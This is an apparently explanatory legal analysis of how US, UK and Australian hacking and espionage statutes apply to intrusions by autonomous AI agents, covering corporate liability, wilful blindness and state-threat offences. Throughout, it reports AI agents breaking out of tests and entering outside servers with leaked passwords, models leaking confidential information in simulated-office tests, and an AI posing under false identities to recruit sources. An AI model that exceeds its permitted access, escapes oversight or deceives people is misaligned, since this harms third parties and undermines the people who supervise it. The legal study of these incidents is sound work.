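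In case A, the hacking offence is fairly easy to prove against anyone investigators can name. The people who approved each move from scouting to attack intended the access, and their cover story about defensive testing suggests they knew it was unauthorised. They could still claim that the AI agent had acted on its own. Kingston describes a British teenager, charged with attacking a computer system, who blamed a malicious program that had supposedly taken over his machine and then erased itself. The jury thought this might be true and acquitted him. Claude's operators would struggle to persuade a jury of something similar if Anthropic has records of them typing their approval.

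### A user gives a broad goal

Suppose a sales manager asks an AI agent to find out what a competitor will charge next year, and the agent logs in to the competitor's server with a leaked password. If the manager hoped for this and kept the wording vague, the manager is as guilty as someone who gave a direct order, though harder to convict. If it never occurred to the manager that the agent might do more than read the competitor's website, the manager did not intend the intrusion, so there is no hacking offence.

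Most of the legal argument is about managers in between, who suspect what the agent may do and would rather not find out. Alston & Bird suggest that courts may ask whether the intrusion was a sufficiently foreseeable result of the instructions. That test comes from negligence law and is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires a conscious objective. Foreseeability would still matter as evidence of that objective. The more obvious it was that the agent would have to break in to complete the task, the harder it is to believe a manager who denies wanting it to.

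The firm also points to wilful blindness, which the US Supreme Court defined in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A company in Hong Kong had copied a French firm's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The court held that a person is wilfully blind to a fact, and so counts as knowing it, if they believe it is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The court distinguished this from recklessness, which is merely knowing of a substantial risk, and from negligence, which is failing to know of a risk one should have known about. *Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but the court took the doctrine from criminal law.

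A manager who believes the agent is probably using stolen passwords, and switches off its activity log so as not to see them, would meet both conditions. Never looking at the log would not be enough unless the manager was trying to avoid finding out. OpenAI's failure to notice the Medicare break-in for nearly two months is not wilful blindness on the known facts, because they don't show that anyone believed break-ins were happening and kept the monitoring poor to avoid finding them.

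The doctrine also has a more basic limit, which Alston & Bird do not mention, because it cannot establish the intention that section 1030(a)(2) requires. It could help prove that a defendant knew an intended access was unauthorised, as the Justice Department's policy and the British and Australian offences require, but not that a defendant who suspected an access would happen also intended it. The manager who switched off the log is still in serious trouble, because a jury could infer from that step that the manager was content for the agent to break in. The prosecutor would, however, have to argue directly for that inference about intention.

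Hallevy's second model, natural-probable-consequence liability, was meant for offences that arise when somebody uses AI for another purpose. Hallevy's example is a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory that identified a worker as a threat to its task and pushed him into a machine, killing him. Under this model, the programmer or user is liable if the crime was a natural, probable consequence of how they built or used the system. Kingston points out that the doctrine Hallevy borrowed applies to people who knew that some criminal scheme was under way. A sales manager with a lawful question is not part of such a scheme. Kingston thinks the model could still work where the offence requires only negligence, or no fault at all, but hacking is neither kind of offence.

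### Nobody intended or expected it

The Medicare break-in is the clearest example, because the task had nothing to do with hacking. The Hugging Face attack is less clear, because OpenAI had told its models to hack, but it meant them to attack computers in its own test, which it had every right to do. Even the broad British offence requires that the access a person intends be unauthorised, and the access the researchers intended was authorised.

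Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that companies could nonetheless be charged under the CFAA with recklessly causing damage. They say a company has arguably disregarded a known risk if it gives a highly capable model hacking tasks, removes its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the internet. They cite *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a 2021 civil case in which a court allowed a CFAA claim to go ahead after a remote software update caused unintended damage to a customer's car.

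This describes recklessness well, but it omits another element of the offence, which is that the person must have intentionally accessed the victim's computer. Both precedents involved intended access and unintended harm. Morris meant his program to enter other people's machines, and Porsche meant to send its update to the car. In case B, nobody intended the access. The offence also requires damage, which the CFAA defines as impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and reading and copying files may not qualify.

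A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the same obstacle in health-care fraud. In its hypothetical example, a hospital tells an AI agent to maximise receipts without breaking the law. After several months the agent starts using false billing codes and defrauds the government. The offence requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully", but the hospital's staff were at worst negligent in failing to catch the errors. According to the commentary, prosecutors are likely to turn to civil statutes, many of which require less proof of fault.

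If no human has the guilty mind, one answer is to look for it in the software, as in Hallevy's third model, direct liability. Kingston considers it relatively simple to attribute an act to an AI system but much harder to attribute a state of mind. That leaves offences that require no guilty mind, so a self-driving car that exceeded the speed limit could, on this view, be guilty of speeding. The model fails for hacking because all three statutes require intention and apply only to persons.

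Somebody in case B might still become guilty partway through. If an engineer notices that an agent is inside a stranger's server and lets it continue because the results are interesting, the engineer wants the access from then on. *R v Miller* (1983) is a comparable English case. A squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to the next room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he did nothing once he knew about the fire he had accidentally started. This seems not to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's staff reportedly noticed the first signs after it had ended. Investigators would want to check the monitoring alerts, and a record of who opened them, before relying on that timing.

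### Does experience supply the missing knowledge?

By the autumn of 2026, American lawyers openly disagreed about whether the CFAA covers these incidents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any long account of the OpenAI incidents, the account would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

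Ohm's test shows that the conduct was of a criminal kind, and that a rule that makes a company safer for using software instead of staff is odd. But as an argument about present law, the test assumes what a prosecutor would have to prove. An employee who used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face would know they were stolen and would intend to get in. Substituting an employee for the software therefore adds a human mind, and the whole difficulty is that the actual case lacks one. Even with that substitution, the facts would not establish the guilt of the employee's managers. They would mainly support a case against the company, which can be held liable for what its employees do.

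Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these incidents under the current statute. He also doubted that amending it would necessarily help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed, arguing that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its AI agents might do. After a second, third or fourth incident, in Kajunju's view, a further break-in is at least "knowing".

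Kajunju is right that the excuse gets weaker each time, but knowing that AI agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that a particular run will do so. Numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one run in a thousand ends in a break-in, and that the runs are independent. A company that starts a single run takes a risk of 0.1 per cent. A company that starts ten thousand can expect about ten break-ins, and the chance of at least one is

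1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995 per cent.

If the company knows these figures, it knows it is practically certain to cause a break-in somewhere, although it cannot tell which run will do it or who the victim will be.

Whether that amounts to intention depends on the country. English juries may find that a person intended a result if it was virtually certain and the person knew it was. Australia's Criminal Code treats people as intending a result if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". These rules, together with the British rule that the intention need not be directed at any particular computer, give Kajunju's argument some force in both countries, at least against a company that kept good statistics and carried on regardless. The argument is weaker in the United States, where the Senate committee's phrase "conscious objective" seems to exclude a break-in that the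 company expected and regretted. Courts also hesitate to say that a builder intends to kill somebody because he knows that someone usually dies on large projects.

No published figures come close to such certainty. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state counts more than 80 losses of control during OpenAI's tests and alleges that the company missed warnings before the attack. These are allegations, and a loss of control need not involve entering anybody else's computer. "Missed" could mean that staff overlooked a warning, which would be careless, or that they read it and went ahead, which would probably be reckless. Neither amounts to the intention that the CFAA requires, so Bailey's advice is the safer guide to the incidents disclosed so far.

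### When the operator is missing

In case C, the break-in at the defence contractor is easy to describe as an offence, but charging anyone with it would be almost impossible. The unknown operator may have ordered it, set a vague goal in the hope that it would happen, or never imagined it. The evidence fits all three possibilities, but only the first two could lead to a conviction. *Saunders & Archer* and wilful blindness do not help, because both require proof of what a particular person wanted or believed. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper on whether the law should punish AI itself, argues that criminal law falls short when nobody can identify a human offender behind the AI's act.

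The delay between launch and break-in would not protect an operator who was identified later. If a spy launched the AI agent in January to steal the contractor's documents, and it succeeded in June, the spy's intention in January is enough, just as Morris was guilty of break-ins that happened while his program was spreading by itself.

That leaves the developer of the open-weight model, who can at least be found. Publishing a general-purpose model does not by itself show that the developer intended access to a contractor's network. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act is wider, covering anyone who supplies a program or data believing it is likely to be used to commit a hacking offence. A developer who released a model built for breaking into computers might be at risk, while one whose model is mostly used to write emails and software would have a much better defence. The prosecutor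 would still have to prove what the developer believed.

### What American officials say they will prosecute

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two weeks before the Medicare break-in and five before the attack on Hugging Face. As Cohen and colleagues quote it, section 4 directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA where somebody "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order also covers "employing AI agents" to take data unlawfully for later use in a crime. It can change which cases prosecutors take first, but as Alston & Bird note, it does not expand the CFAA. "Utilizes" and "employing" describe somebody who uses an AI agent on purpose, so the order fits case A but adds little to case B. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they warn that companies testing AI agents with reduced safeguards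 may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier.

Officials have since been cautious. Associated Press reports that Todd Blanche, the attorney general, was not planning for the Justice Department to regulate AI, but promised an investigation "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". That promise does not commit the department to act until somebody decides that a crime has occurred. Kash Patel, the FBI director, called the autonomous attacks "the new frontier" when Senator Josh Hawley asked about them in September. Patel proposed pursuing people who build models to commit crimes, but said the authorities should not punish those who create something lawful that a criminal then alters and spreads. These remarks do not address a lawful company whose own unaltered model breaks into somebody's server while doing its job. When Associated Press published its report in late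 September, the FBI had announced no investigation.

State officials moved sooner. Mack (2026) reported in early August, in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, that fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack. The states have their own computer-crime laws, and the Justice Department's charging policy does not bind them. In a case about intention, the most useful evidence would be internal messages from before the test that show who thought the agents might get out and what they decided to do about it.

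## Espionage and state-secrets offences

An espionage charge concerns information and who gets it, rather than entry to a computer, as a hacking charge does. A prosecutor therefore usually has to prove that the information was of a protected kind, that the defendant had a harmful purpose, and that a foreign government was behind the act or would gain from it. As of December 2026, no prosecutor was publicly known to have brought an espionage charge over an AI agent's intrusion, and no published official opinion addressed whether these statutes can apply to one. American prosecutors did charge Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with economic espionage for China's benefit, but they accused him of stealing AI technology, not of an intrusion by an AI agent.

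| Offence | Who can commit it | State of mind | Foreign link |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 793(a), gathering defence information | Person or company | Purpose of getting such information, with intent or reason to believe it will hurt the United States or help a foreign nation | None beyond that belief |
| US, section 793(e), keeping or passing it on | Person or company | Wilfulness | None |
| US, section 793(f), losing it | Whoever was entrusted with it or lawfully held it | Gross negligence | None |
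| US, section 794, delivering it | Person or company | Intent or reason to believe, as in 793(a) | Delivery, or an attempt, to a foreign government or its people |
| US, section 951, acting for a foreign government | Individual | Agreement to act under direction or control | A foreign government or official in charge |
| US, section 1831, economic espionage | Person or company | Knowing theft, intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government | None beyond that intention or knowledge |
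| UK, section 1, protected information | Person or company | A purpose the person knows, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the UK | Foreign power condition |
| UK, section 3, assisting a foreign intelligence service | Person or company | Intention to assist, or conduct the person ought to know is likely to assist | A foreign intelligence service |
| UK, section 18, preparation | Person or company | Intention that espionage or certain other acts will follow | Depends on the act intended |
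| Australia, section 91.1(2), reckless espionage | Person or company | Recklessness about national security | Information reaches, or will reach, a foreign principal |
| Australia, section 92A.1, trade secrets | Person or company | Dishonesty | Conduct for a foreign government principal |

An AI agent can bring about the physical part of most of these offences, since "obtains" and "copies" describe events that can happen without anyone knowing. Whether a document was secret is also a matter of fact. But only a human can have the purpose, belief or dishonesty in the third column, unless legal rules attribute such a state of mind to a company, based on a human's state of mind or the company's own failings.

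### The United States

Sections 793 and 794 of title 18 come from the *Espionage Act* of 1917. Section 793, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, first covers people who seek information about the national defence "with intent or reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), in which a naval investigator had sold intelligence reports to a Soviet agent, the Supreme Court held that "reason to believe" requires bad faith rather than carelessness. The defendant must also have been seeking defence information. OpenAI's researchers wanted figures on medicine spending, so they would not have met this condition even if their AI agent had come across military files.

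Section 794 covers delivering defence information, directly or indirectly, to a foreign government or to its representatives or citizens. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, or death in some cases, compared with ten years under section 793.

Carelessness is enough only under section 793(f), which punishes a person who is entrusted with defence information, or lawfully holds it, and through gross negligence lets it be removed, lost or stolen. An AI company whose software broke into a defence contractor would not have been entrusted with that information. The offence could therefore apply more easily to the contractor's head of security than to the AI company.

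The gross-negligence provision could also apply to officials who give AI agents access to secrets. Graves (2026) argues in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that an AI agent working inside an intelligence agency is in a position like an insider's, although it does not betray anyone for money or ideology. Graves describes Anthropic's tests in simulated offices, where some models leaked confidential information. If an agency's AI agent leaked classified files, investigators would look at whoever had approved its access. A conviction would still be unusual, because prosecutors have hardly ever used the provision. James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 2016 that he knew of only one such case since 1917.

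Section 951 makes it a crime to act in the United States as an "agent of a foreign government" without notifying the attorney general. It defines such an agent as "an individual who agrees to operate" there under a foreign government's direction or control. An AI agent can operate under direction, but it is not an individual and cannot agree to anything. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute to mean a human being, so the word probably excludes companies too. In *United States v. Rafiekian* (2021), an appeals court held that a person who merely acts in parallel with a government's interests has not agreed to act under its control.

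The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act uses a similar term, "agent of a foreign power", but it lets a special court authorise surveillance rather than creating an espionage offence. The court needs probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The term probably does not cover an AI agent. The Act's definition of "person" includes any "group, entity, association, corporation, or foreign power", and a lawyer might argue that an AI agent is an entity, but the neighbouring words describe organisations of people. The main espionage provision in the definition of "agent of a foreign power" also requires somebody who "knowingly" gathers intelligence. In case A investigators would not need to argue the point, because they could seek an order against the people running the software.

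Under section 1831 of the separate statute on trade secrets, a person commits economic espionage by knowingly stealing, copying or receiving a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Organisations can also commit the offence, and their maximum fine is $10 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater. If a prosecutor cannot prove the foreign link, they can turn to section 1832, which covers commercial theft for anyone's benefit. That section requires the defendant to intend to profit from the secret and to intend or know that its owner will be harmed.

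### The United Kingdom

Section 1 of the *National Security Act 2023* makes it an offence to obtain, copy, record, retain or disclose protected information. Protected information is anything to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be restricted, to protect the United Kingdom's safety or interests. It need not be formally classified. The person must act for a purpose that they know, or ought reasonably to know from other matters known to them, is prejudicial to the United Kingdom. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

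"Ought reasonably to know" is much easier to prove than wilful blindness, but it applies only to the character of a purpose that somebody actually had. The House of Lords considered similar words from an older Act in *Chandler v DPP* (1962), where protesters had planned to block a military airfield, believing that disrupting nuclear weapons was good for the country. The court upheld their convictions because their immediate aim was to stop the airfield working. A defendant therefore can't escape conviction by disagreeing with the government about what is good for Britain. Case B differs from *Chandler* because nobody in it means to take the files.

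The prosecution must also establish the foreign power condition in section 31. It can show that the conduct, or a course of conduct that included it, was carried out "for or on behalf of a foreign power", and that the defendant knew this or ought to have known it. Conduct counts as carried out for a foreign power if that power instigated, directed, controlled or funded it, collaborated in it or agreed to it, even through a chain of companies. Alternatively, the prosecution can show that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign power, in which case it need not identify which one.

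The phrase "course of conduct" in section 31 is useful against people who leave the details to software. Parliament has since used it in a parallel condition for state-linked bodies. The Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) state that the phrase confirms that a general tasking is enough, without an order for the particular act. If section 31 is read the same way, a ministry that told a contractor to collect secrets from British industry would not need to have approved every target the contractor's AI agent chose.

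That parallel condition comes from the National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, which lets a minister designate bodies involved in espionage and other hostile activity. *The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 explained* (2026), by the law firm Gherson, takes the view that designation means prosecutors need not prove the link with a state in each case. They would still have to connect the defendant with the designated body. The Home Office notes rule out designating an individual, so the power could not be used against a lone operator. An AI agent does not look like a "body" either, but a front company that runs such an agent would.

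Section 3 makes it an offence to do anything intended to give a foreign intelligence service material help in carrying out activities in Britain, or activities elsewhere that harm British interests. It also covers conduct that the person ought to know is likely to give such help. The offence has no foreign power condition and does not depend on secret information. The Act lists supplying services as an example of such help. In case A, a British hosting company that kept renting servers to the group after a credible warning about who the customers were could therefore be guilty, even if it did not share their aims. A company deceived by the story about defensive testing would have a much better defence. Where the conduct took place wholly abroad, section 3 applies only to British persons and people working for the Crown, so it would not cover a foreign developer that did everything overseas.

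Sections 1 and 18 have no such limit, and section 36 confirms that foreigners and foreign companies can commit these offences abroad. A person commits the section 18 offence by preparing for espionage with the necessary intention, even if they have not chosen a target. A spy who configured an AI agent to steal British defence secrets could therefore face life imprisonment even if the agent never got through a firewall. Section 18 does not cover a developer whose negligence made possible an intrusion that nobody intended.

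Section 35 refers to neglect, but it does not help with case B. If a company commits an offence because of an officer's neglect, the officer is also guilty. The company must still have committed the offence, with the required purpose and foreign link, and a director's poor supervision of an AI agent cannot supply either.

### Australia

Legislation passed in 2018 introduced the current form of Australia's espionage offences, which are in Part 5.2 of the *Criminal Code Act 1995*. They come closer than the American and British offences to punishing recklessness about the consequences. Under section 91.1(2), according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' guide *Espionage*, a person can face 25 years in prison for dealing with classified or national-security information while reckless about whether this would prejudice Australia's national security. The information must also have reached a foreign principal,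 or be about to reach one as a result. Section 91.2(2) is wider. Sydney Criminal Lawyers list no requirement that the information be classified or concern national security, and the maximum is 20 years.

These offences seem to treat the foreign link as a result of the defendant's conduct. The prosecution need not show that the defendant wanted a foreign government to have the information. But where an offence specifies a result and no fault element for it, the general part of the Code requires recklessness. The defendant must have known of a substantial risk that the information would reach a foreign principal, and have taken that risk without justification.

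"Dealing" includes possessing, copying, concealing and publishing. The offences fall under what the legal database AustLII calls category D, the Code's broadest geographical jurisdiction, so they apply whether or not the conduct or its results occurred in Australia.

Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Intentional Foreign Interference by Influencing a Targeted Person* lists the types of foreign principal, starting with foreign government principals and foreign political organisations. The list has no exception for allies, so it includes the American and British governments. An ordinary foreign company is a foreign principal only if a foreign government or another listed body owns, directs or controls it, so OpenAI's American nationality does not make it one.

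Other Australian offences require a closer connection to a foreign principal. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Conduct on Behalf of Foreign Principal* explains that section 91.8(3) covers a person who acts for or with a foreign principal and is reckless about whether the conduct involves espionage. The trade-secrets offence in section 92A.1 carries up to 15 years in prison, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Theft of trade secrets involving a foreign government principal*. It requires dishonesty, and the explanatory memorandum on the Federal Register of Legislation describes its target as theft on behalf of a foreign government. A company whose AI agent copied a rival's designs by accident would fall outside the offence because it was not dishonest and was not acting for a foreign government.

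### Case A: finding the right charge

The people who approved each stage of the 2025 campaign had a purpose and, if Anthropic is right, a foreign government's backing. The right charge depends on what the AI agent took. If it took designs from a technology or chemical company, American prosecutors would look to section 1831, since the group presumably knew that China's government would benefit. Sections 793 and 794 would require defence information. Section 951 is a poor fit for operators who stayed abroad, because it covers people who agree to operate within the United States, and an AI agent running on an American server is not such a person.

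British prosecutors could use section 1 of the National Security Act 2023 for protected government information and section 2 for trade secrets. Section 2 has the same foreign power condition as section 1 and a maximum sentence of 14 years. It applies to conduct wholly abroad only if a British person or company held the secret. Prosecutors could also charge preparatory acts. As with hacking, autonomy makes little difference to these charges, because a person who tells software to copy a file has copied it.

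Proving the state link is likely to be harder. Anthropic's public statement would not be enough for a court, but tasking messages, salaries or a contract with a ministry would be. Evidence that material was selected for its intelligence value might also be enough, because British law accepts an intention to benefit a foreign power without proof that the power gave an order. A prosecutor with good evidence of hacking but weak evidence of the state link might prefer the hacking charge, which also avoids the objection that espionage is a political offence for which other countries need not extradite.

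### Case B: no purpose and no foreign principal

The Medicare break-in lacks both elements that turn an intrusion into espionage. Nobody is known to have wanted the non-public files, let alone for a purpose that would harm Australia, and no foreign government is known to have asked for the work, paid for it or received the results. The two elements are independent. If an OpenAI engineer had deliberately taken the files out of curiosity, there would have been a guilty person but still no foreign principal.

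The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, is part of the British state, so when its AI agents took unsanctioned actions online, a foreign government was running them for the purposes of American and Australian law. But nobody at the institute is known to have wanted the actions. If such an agent had copied Australian defence documents, the institute's staff would in theory have faced greater legal risk than OpenAI's, because they were working for a foreign principal and some Australian offences require only recklessness about the other elements. No published account suggests that the agents took anything of the kind.

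Recklessness is harder to show for espionage than for a break-in, because more things have to go wrong. Take again the imaginary company whose runs end in a break-in one time in a thousand. Suppose that one break-in in a hundred reaches sensitive defence material, and that one time in ten the AI agent leaves this material where a foreign government obtains it. The chance for each run is then

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = one in a million.

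Over ten thousand runs, the chance of at least one such event is about 1 per cent, even though a break-in of some kind is almost certain. Australian courts could reasonably disagree about whether 1 per cent is a "substantial" risk when the consequence is this grave. If a company ran its agents against defence contractors' systems, the chance would be much higher and prosecutors would have a much stronger case.

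Trespass is the closer comparison for case B, because a trespasser enters without permission and may do so for reasons unrelated to the owner's secrets or another state. In British state-threats law, section 5 of the *National Security Act 2023* similarly prohibits unauthorised access to a "prohibited place" such as a military site. The prosecution need not prove a prejudicial purpose or the involvement of a foreign power, but it must prove that the person knew, or ought to have known from other matters known to them, that their conduct was unauthorised. The section covers access "by electronic or remote means" and anyone who "causes an unmanned vehicle or device" to enter.

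Parliament therefore provided for machines by making the person who causes the entry responsible. It is uncertain whether this covers an AI agent that nobody sent. A prosecutor could argue that the company knew about earlier break-ins. The defence would answer that its staff did not know any access was happening, and that courts usually read some mental element into an offence that does not specify one. The offence also covers only certain places, including Crown land used for defence, the intelligence agencies' own sites, and any land or building in the country used to develop or produce equipment for the armed forces. A weapons contractor's factory would therefore count, but a health agency's offices normally would not. Offenders face a fine or up to about six months in prison, compared with life under section 1.

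### Keeping what the AI agent took

The legal position can change when a human finds out what an AI agent has done. Suppose a company discovers from its logs that one of its agents has copied documents about a missile from an American contractor. Until then, nobody had a guilty mind, but the company's staff now know that they hold documents they should not have.

Section 793(e) fits this situation well. It applies to people with unauthorised possession of defence documents or information who wilfully keep them and fail to deliver them to the official entitled to receive them. For information rather than documents, the holder must also have reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. No foreign government has to be involved. Harold Martin, a National Security Agency contractor who took home a huge amount of secret material, was sentenced to nine years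 in prison in 2019 for wilful retention, although prosecutors did not show that he had passed any of it on.

OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Services Australia about the Medicare incident after recording it. If the files had been missile documents, a prosecutor could have asked why the company waited. An honest explanation that it was still investigating would be a reasonable answer to a charge of wilfulness, but much less convincing if internal messages showed staff discussing how to avoid embarrassment.

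Deleting everything would also be risky, since the files and logs are evidence. If they contained defence secrets, giving them to outside investigators without security clearance could be a new disclosure to people not entitled to receive them. The sensible course is to isolate the material, restrict access and ask the government that owns it what to do next.

The company's legal risk depends partly on which government it tells. To a British or Australian court, the United States is a foreign power. If an American company found Australian defence files among the material its agent had taken and gave them to the Pentagon, it would have intentionally made them available to a foreign principal. Even if the exchange was friendly and the harm slight, the company would be relying on prosecutors' discretion and on arguments about its state of mind.

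British law is narrower on simple retention. Section 1 covers retaining information, and the Act defines conduct to include omissions, so leaving files on a server can count. But the offence also requires a prejudicial purpose and that the foreign power condition be met, so a company that kept the documents through indecision would not commit it, though one that offered them to a foreign ministry probably would. In Australia, possession is a form of "dealing", but reckless espionage also requires that the information reach a foreign principal. The 2018 legislation added separate secrecy offences, some of which cover outsiders who deal with certain classified information. These would be the more natural charge against a company that merely kept it.

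A company might also keep material an AI agent has taken because it is commercially useful. If the sales manager from the earlier example discovers that an agent has copied a competitor's price list, and then uses the list to win a contract, liability under section 1832 is a real possibility. The section covers possession of a trade secret by somebody who knows that another "obtained" it "without authorization", with the intentions to profit and to harm described above. The manager's innocence at the time of the break-in would not be a defence. If the company has already trained a new model on the material, deleting the files would not remove what the model had learned from them, and no court has decided whether keeping such a model amounts to keeping the secret.

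### Case C: the documents on the public website

Publication brings case C closer to espionage than case B, but it does not establish who is guilty. Documents about a weapons system are plainly defence information, and a foreign intelligence service could read them once they are published. If the missing operator planned this, sections 793 and 794 could both apply, because delivery can be indirect. A hobbyist who set a vague task would have committed neither offence.

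In Britain a prosecutor would have to prove that the operator intended to help a foreign power, but not which one. Australian law is again the most favourable to the prosecution. Making information "available" can include putting it where someone else can access it, so a public posting might satisfy the foreign-link requirement without evidence that a particular intelligence service had read the page. Proving recklessness would still require evidence of what the operator knew.

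The website's owner may be easier to find. Once a government tells the owner what the documents are, leaving them online is a human decision. In the United States, that decision could support a charge of wilful retention or disclosure, although a news publisher would have strong free-speech arguments. The charge would cover only what the owner did after the warning, not the break-in, and it would not show that the unknown operator was a spy.

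### When the AI agent is the handler

An AI agent might also persuade a person to steal the secrets. *The Digital Case Officer*, a paper by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, describes how AI could identify potential sources, study their grievances and hold hundreds of long conversations with them at once. In the paper's fictional example, a system called MARA detects that a foreign researcher is unhappy at work. An intelligence officer approves contact, MARA chats to the researcher for a week under a false identity, and the officer then takes over. The paper recommends that an accountable human make the final decision to recruit a source and decide what the source is told to do.

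*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) defines espionage as case officers collecting secrets from foreign sources, which assumes a human on each side. Most of the statutes do not depend on that assumption. A source who knowingly sends defence documents to a foreign service has delivered them to a foreign government, whether an officer or a program wrote the messages to the source. Software is not the government's "representative" or "employee" under section 794, but this does not matter because the documents reach the government through it. In Britain, the source may also have committed the offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service, and may have committed a further offence under section 17 by taking its money.

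The officers who run the system can be guilty too. Australia has a specific offence of soliciting or procuring espionage, and approving an approach to a named person is strong evidence of intention. If the service told the AI agent to find useful people in Canberra and never saw the names, the officers would still have intended it to recruit somebody. Their liability would be less clear if they had wanted only a list of candidates and the agent made the offers without permission. Either way, the source's liability would depend on the source's own knowledge and conduct.

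If an AI agent with no operator, pursuing a forgotten task, posed as a Russian intelligence officer and bought documents from an American official, the official could still be guilty of attempted espionage even though no foreign government was involved. Section 794 covers attempts, and a deceived source is no less guilty because the buyer is software. Jareh Dalke, a former National Security Agency employee, received almost 22 years in 2024 for trying to send secrets to Russia, although the supposed Russian was an undercover FBI employee. In Britain, a jury convicted Howard Phillips in 2025 of intending to assist Russian intelligence, although the two Russians he thought he was helping were undercover officers.

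However, some charges would fail. Section 951 requires an agreement to act under a real foreign government's direction or control, and it does not cover attempts. A conspiracy needs at least two people, so the official could not conspire with the AI agent alone. A section 794 charge would also fail if the official knew that the buyer was not a foreign government and had no reason to think that a foreign government would benefit. The remaining offence would be passing defence information to somebody not entitled to it.

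A human source deserves the most sympathy when they do not know that the work is espionage. Mulligan suggests that a security service's AI could advertise small paid jobs, such as taking a photograph, to people nearby. A foreign service could use the same method to gather information about a naval base through a hundred harmless-looking errands. Someone paid £20 to photograph a gate for a "delivery survey" would probably be innocent. If their fifth job was to report when the armed guards change over, they might not be, because British law takes account of what a person ought to have realised from the facts they knew.

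## When the company itself can be held liable

A company cannot act or think for itself, so a court can convict it of hacking or espionage only by treating people's conduct and state of mind as the company's own. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have different rules for this. In Case A, if the managing director of a contractor tells an AI agent to steal a defence supplier's designs for a foreign state, the director's guilt will normally make the contractor guilty in all three countries. Case B is harder because most of the rules require a guilty employee, and there may not be one.

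### American law: the employee's crime becomes the company's

Under a doctrine called respondeat superior, federal courts hold a company guilty if an employee or legal agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. This applies even if the employee is junior or disobeying orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's buyer in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop using a supplier that would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions to the city. The hotel's managers had told the buyer not to do this, but an appeals court upheld the company's conviction.

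An AI company would therefore be at serious risk of criminal liability if one researcher deliberately used an AI agent to break into a website for a company project, even if the staff handbook prohibited it. If no employee did anything like this, there is no crime to attribute to the company. A commentary on Mondaq quotes a 2009 appeals court decision against the tobacco company Philip Morris, under which corporate liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

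A prosecutor might try to treat the AI agent as the employee, much as Paul Ohm did when he invited senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Two sources weigh against this: the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's assistant as a tool, and the American summary of agency law treats programs as instruments. Even a court that accepted the label would need a mental element to attribute to the company. According to the Mondaq commentary, an AI system's "intent" may be too opaque to prove. That objection is weaker when AI agents write out their plans as they work, because a log might record a decision to get round a login page. But no American rule treats a plan in a log as the intention of the company that owns the server.

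The other possibility is to combine what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report cash transactions above that amount but did not report these. Some employees may have known about the reporting duty and others about the cheques, so the judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. The appeals court approved, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing information among its staff.

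Other courts have been wary of this collective-knowledge theory, and some lawyers think *Bank of New England* was really about a bank that avoided finding out. Suppose one engineer knows AI agents sometimes escape from tests, another knows that tonight's test can reach the internet, and a third knows that nobody will read the alerts until Monday. Together they know of a serious risk that none of them may have fully appreciated alone. But the CFAA requires an intention to enter a stranger's computer, and adding up their knowledge does not produce one. In *Bank of New England*, the prosecution also had to prove that the bank acted wilfully, and relied on evidence that it was indifferent to its reporting duty.

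### British law: more managers count, but they must still be guilty

British companies used to be much harder to convict. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains that, under the identification doctrine, prosecutors had to show that someone representing the company's "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket charged full price for washing powder that its posters offered at a discount. The House of Lords held that the branch manager, who had failed to check, was too junior to be identified with Tesco, so the company escaped conviction.

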